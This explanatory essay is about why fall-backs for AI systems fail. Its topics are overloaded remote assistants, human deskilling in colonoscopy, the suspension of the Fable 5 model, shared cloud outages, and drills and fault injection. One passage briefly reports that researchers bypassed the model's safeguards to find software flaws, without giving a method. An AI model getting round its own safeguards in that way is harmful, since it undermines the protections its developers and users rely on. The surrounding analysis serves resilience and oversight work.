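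Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 cars for each assistant, compared with 150 in the example, and the assistants can concentrate on one city if only that city loses power. They could not do that if a faulty software update made cars everywhere need help. If all 3,000 cars needed help at once and each request took a minute, the last car would wait about 43 minutes.

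A fall-back that copes with occasional requests can be overwhelmed when many AI agents need it at once. If a company tells 200 coding agents to ask an engineer whenever their search tool fails, one broken tool can produce 200 questions at once, even if the engineers normally get three a day.

### When the backup is a person

A human backup can fail for lack of practice as well as lack of time. Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants, describes the problem. Designers automate a process partly because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people whatever they can't automate, which usually includes taking over when the automation fails. Operators lose skills they don't use. Those who only monitor a process may also know too little about its current state to take control quickly. And people can't watch a display attentively for much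 more than half an hour if almost nothing happens on it.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. She also noted that the first operators of automated plants had learned their skills by running the process by hand, which later operators would not have done.

#### Doctors who had used AI

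The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting growths in late 2021. After that, whether doctors used the system depended on the date of the examination. The study compared unaided examinations from the three months before the system was introduced with unaided ones from the three months after.

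| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided examinations | 795 | 648 |
| Examinations that found an adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had, on average, almost 28 years of experience.

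The comparison was not randomised, though, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and they did almost twice as many examinations in the second period. The centres with the highest detection rates had the largest falls, which could partly be a return to their normal level after an unusually good period. The study also had no data on how long doctors spent looking.

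The examinations with AI are another reason for caution. Doctors using AI found an adenoma in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before AI arrived, although the difference could be due to chance. If lost skill were the whole explanation, we might expect the AI to have made up for it. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that comparing AI-assisted examinations with unaided ones done after AI arrived makes AI look more helpful than it is, because the doctors' unaided performance has already got worse.

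A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. For less experienced doctors, the rate was 31.9% before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal, but the difference between the first and last periods disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the patients and other factors.

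The results of both trials can be right, because they measured doctors at different stages of AI use. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once the AI is gone. That is reassuring for a permanent return to unaided work, but less so for a fall-back. When an AI system fails without warning, the fall-back depends on how well people work in the first hours, while they are still used to having the AI.

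The Polish result also casts doubt on regular practice as a remedy. The doctors still did 47% of their examinations without AI in the second period, so if their detection did get worse, it was probably not because they had forgotten how to examine a bowel. Budzyń and colleagues think that people who rely on such a system may become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. A team that keeps an engineer in reserve should therefore schedule unaided work for the engineer and measure how well it is done.

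### When a model becomes unavailable

A supplier can also withdraw a model that works well. On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic received a US export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or its sister model, Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

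The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputed that this justified a recall. Anthropic's later tests showed that weaker models could find the same flaws. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

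The order covered only foreign nationals, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by shutting both models off for everyone. A company that may have to withdraw a service from some users would do well to prepare a way to do so without cutting off the rest.

Customers had no time to prepare either. Few had probably come to depend heavily on such a new model, and Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a team that had kept its previous setup could return to it. The same order would have done much more harm if companies had been building on the model for a year.

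#### What a second supplier has in common with the first

Customers could also get Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, but the suspension applied there too. Buying the model from all three would have protected a company well against a cloud outage but not against the order. The table shows what different backups cover for a company that normally uses one model on one cloud.

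| Backup | Works if the model is suspended | Works if the first cloud is down |
|---|---|---|
| The same model on a second cloud | no | yes |
| An older model on the same cloud | yes | no |
| Another developer's model on the same cloud | yes | no |
| Another developer's model on a second cloud | yes | yes |
| A downloaded model on the company's own machines | yes | yes |

Even the last two rows depend on what else the backup shares with the primary system. For instance, two developers in one country answer to the same government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

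A fall-back can fail along with the main system if both depend on the same infrastructure, and a list of suppliers may not show that they do. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude for several hours. A customer who kept one as a backup for the other could have lost both, although neither company's models were at fault. By Cloudflare's account, a database change doubled the size of a file used to detect bots, and the software that read the file crashed because the file exceeded a fixed limit. Most of Cloudflare's customers also couldn't log in to its control panel, which many would have used to route their traffic around the problem.

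AI developers rent much of their computing from a few cloud companies, so two models with different names may well run in the same data centres. Suppose that each of two suppliers is unavailable 1% of the time. If their outages are independent, both are down at the same time for about 53 minutes a year. Under the beta-factor model, this rises to about 44 hours if half of each supplier's outages come from a shared cloud.

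#### The substitute that nobody tested

A backup model that responds promptly can still break the system around it. Teams adjust their instructions, limits and checks to the model they use every day, and a backup may format its answers differently, use tools in another order or request help less often. In Yang's tests, GPT-5.5 requested human review far more often than the other judges. A team that switched from it to one of the others in an emergency would therefore send fewer cases to people, without having decided to reduce human oversight.

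Switching to a fall-back can also remove redundancy. Suppose the online shop's two reviewing models, A and B, each miss 10% of faulty changes and jointly miss 4.6%, as in the earlier example with φ = 0.4. If B's supplier goes down and the shop sends B's reviews to a second copy of A, φ might rise to 0.8. The joint miss rate would then rise to 8.2%, although each reviewer is as accurate as before and every change still gets two approvals.

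Returning to the original model may not restore the system that the team tested either. After Fable 5 came back with a stricter safety classifier, some users reported worse performance, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Providers also sometimes change a model without suspending it. For example, one of Yang's judges ran on a version that Yang hadn't requested.

### Finding the weakness before the emergency

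In these cases, ordinary operation gave almost no information about whether the fall-back would work. Waymo's remote staff handled their usual requests every day, and a backup supplier produces no errors if it is never called. To find these weaknesses, teams have to create the conditions in which the fall-back would fail.

The simplest remedy is to use it regularly. Backups often break without anyone noticing, for instance because a password expires or a newer database no longer accepts the old code. If each test finds and repairs any such fault, then for reasonably frequent tests:

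chance that the backup is broken when needed ≈ time between tests / (2 × average time until it breaks)

Suppose the script that restores the shop's last good version breaks about once every two years. If the shop tests it monthly, there is about a 2% chance that it will be broken when needed. With yearly tests, the chance is about 21%, and if nobody has tested it for three years, it is 78%. Constantly sending a small share of normal work through the backup is better than monthly testing, because a fault then shows up within hours.

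Engineers can also cause failures on purpose, a practice called fault injection. Netflix made it famous with Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down the company's own servers at random during working hours, when engineers were there to respond. A team with AI agents should inject wrong answers as well as outages, since an AI component that fails usually still gives an answer. In a copy of the shop that no customer uses, engineers could give the coding agent an outdated page about rounding, or make the reviewer approve a planted bug.

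Testing one failure at a time would have missed the problem in San Francisco, because one car at one dark signal would have got its answer within seconds. A useful drill makes every agent lose the same tool at once, then measures how long the last agent waits for help. A simulation of the queue is a reasonable substitute when nobody can stage the real event, such as a citywide blackout. If the drill shows that the company would need 25 times its usual staff, the company will probably have to reduce the number of questions agents ask or find them a safe place to wait.

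Drills also help a team choose a trigger for changing the rules. In the invented blackout, a car that sent its request just nine seconds after the first one would face a two-minute wait. An ordinary program could monitor the expected wait. Once it passed two minutes, the program could stop sending cars into the area and tell those already there to park, so that a mayor wouldn't have to phone the chief executive first.

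People and programs that rely on a system need to know when it has switched to its fall-back. If the shop's gate records which model reviewed each change, it can also refuse a second approval from the model that gave the first. But knowing about the switch is not enough. The Polish doctors could see whether the AI was marking growths on their screens, and their unaided detection rate still fell.

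Even a good record of drills leaves a lot of uncertainty. If a fall-back works in 12 realistic monthly drills, a team can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 22% of the time. So the shop should also decide who will close the checkout, and how, if switching back to the old version fails.
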